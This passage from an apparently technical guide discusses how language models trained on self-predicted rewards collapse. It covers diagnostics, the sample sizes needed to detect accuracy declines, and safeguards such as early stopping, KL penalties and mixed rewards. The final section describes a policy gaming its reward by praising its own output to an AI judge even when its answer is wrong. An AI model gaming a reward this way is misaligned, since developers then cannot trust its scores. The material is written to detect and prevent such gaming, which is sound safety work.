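|---|---|---|
| Self-predicted reward and accuracy on labelled questions | The reward rises while accuracy falls | Misses problems with kinds of task that aren't in the labelled set |
| Frequency of the most common answer | Unrelated questions get the same answer | Varied answers can also be wrong |
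| Entropy | It falls much faster than in training with an answer key | It also falls when a model correctly becomes more certain |
| Response length | Responses suddenly become much shorter or longer | Misses convincing errors of normal length |
| Repetition | The same phrases or sentences recur | Misses short wrong answers |

Only the first measurement compares the model's work with the ground truth. A difference between reward and accuracy isn't a problem in itself. The average majority-vote reward can never be lower than accuracy on the same rollouts, because no answer is more common than the majority answer. The developer should look for a growing difference and, above all, falling accuracy. Certainty rewards use a different scale from accuracy, so only the direction of change is comparable.

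The level of entropy is also a poor guide to when a model will collapse. He et al. found that Qwen and Llama base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner. Tracking how entropy changes within one run is more useful.

The labelled set has to be large enough to reveal a decline. If a model answers about half of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

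$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}.$$

With 200 questions, the standard error of a score is about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of 200 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt2\times3.5$, or about 5 points, so it has to be about 10 points, or two standard errors, to stand out from chance. Detecting a 3-point difference this way would take about 2,200 questions per checkpoint. On a 30-question competition such as AIME, a single score has a standard error of about 9 points. Sampling many answers to each question measures performance on those 30 problems more precisely, but it doesn't make them more representative of other problems.

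Using the same questions for both checkpoints makes the comparison more sensitive, because questions with unchanged results cancel out. Suppose that between two checkpoints, 24 of the 200 questions change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 8 points, which wouldn't stand out with separate sets. But the standard error of the paired difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(24+8)-(24-8)^2/200}}{200}\approx2.8\text{ points},$$

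so the decline is nearly three standard errors. Developers can save a lot of labelling this way, as long as they keep the questions out of training.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A second labelled set can confirm a decline before anyone stops the run. It can also give a fairer estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy, because the best score on the first set is probably partly luck.

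For robots, 200 labelled items mean 200 physical attempts, with a person or a sensor recording whether each one succeeded.

### What each safeguard has been shown to prevent

Early stopping can preserve the gains from the first part of training. In He and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked and then declined, so saving the best checkpoint would have avoided most of the loss. But a peak is easier to identify after the run than during it, and with few labelled questions, accuracy can fall several points before the decline becomes clear. Stopping also doesn't correct mistakes the model has already learned.

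A KL penalty has mostly delayed the problem. Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked much like stopping earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. He and colleagues found that, with majority voting, a penalty of 0.005 postponed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady. Among their certainty rewards, the penalty prevented eventual collapse only with self-certainty. A self-predicted reward changes as the policy changes, so the best balance between reward and penalty also changes during training, whereas a fixed reward has a single best balance.

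Changes to how the model samples and updates can also extend a run. With majority voting, He and colleagues' model collapsed within 180 steps when it used 32 rollouts per question and within 220 when it used 16. With 8 or fewer, it stayed stable for the whole pass through the data, but a pass takes only about 270 steps at 64 problems per step, so the difference in run length is modest. More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they also seem to make the model settle on the majority answer sooner.

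The number of updates per batch of rollouts matters more. Making 64 small updates from the same batch led to collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates used rewards computed for an older version of the policy. Making one update per batch was the most stable. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 delayed collapse with three of the certainty rewards but made self-certainty training worse.

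Of the ways to prevent collapse under majority voting, training on few problems has the best direct evidence, which comes from He and colleagues' repeated runs with 32 problems. It suits a developer adapting a model to a small set of questions, but not one who needs the model to learn from a large and varied collection. Its protection also depends on the reward, because training on a small set of programming problems with self-certainty as the reward still damaged Jin and colleagues' model.

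Mixed rewards add information that the other safeguards lack, since part of the score comes from an outside check. If that part is small, though, it may not offset the gain from self-praise. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, program checks supply a tenth of the reward, on the same 25-point scale as the judge's scores. If the two are simply weighted and added, failing the program check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while praise that raises each of the judge's five ratings by one point adds 4.5. The policy could then raise its reward by praising itself, even if its prediction were wrong. The developers also took other measures against self-praise, so their results don't isolate the effect of the program checks.
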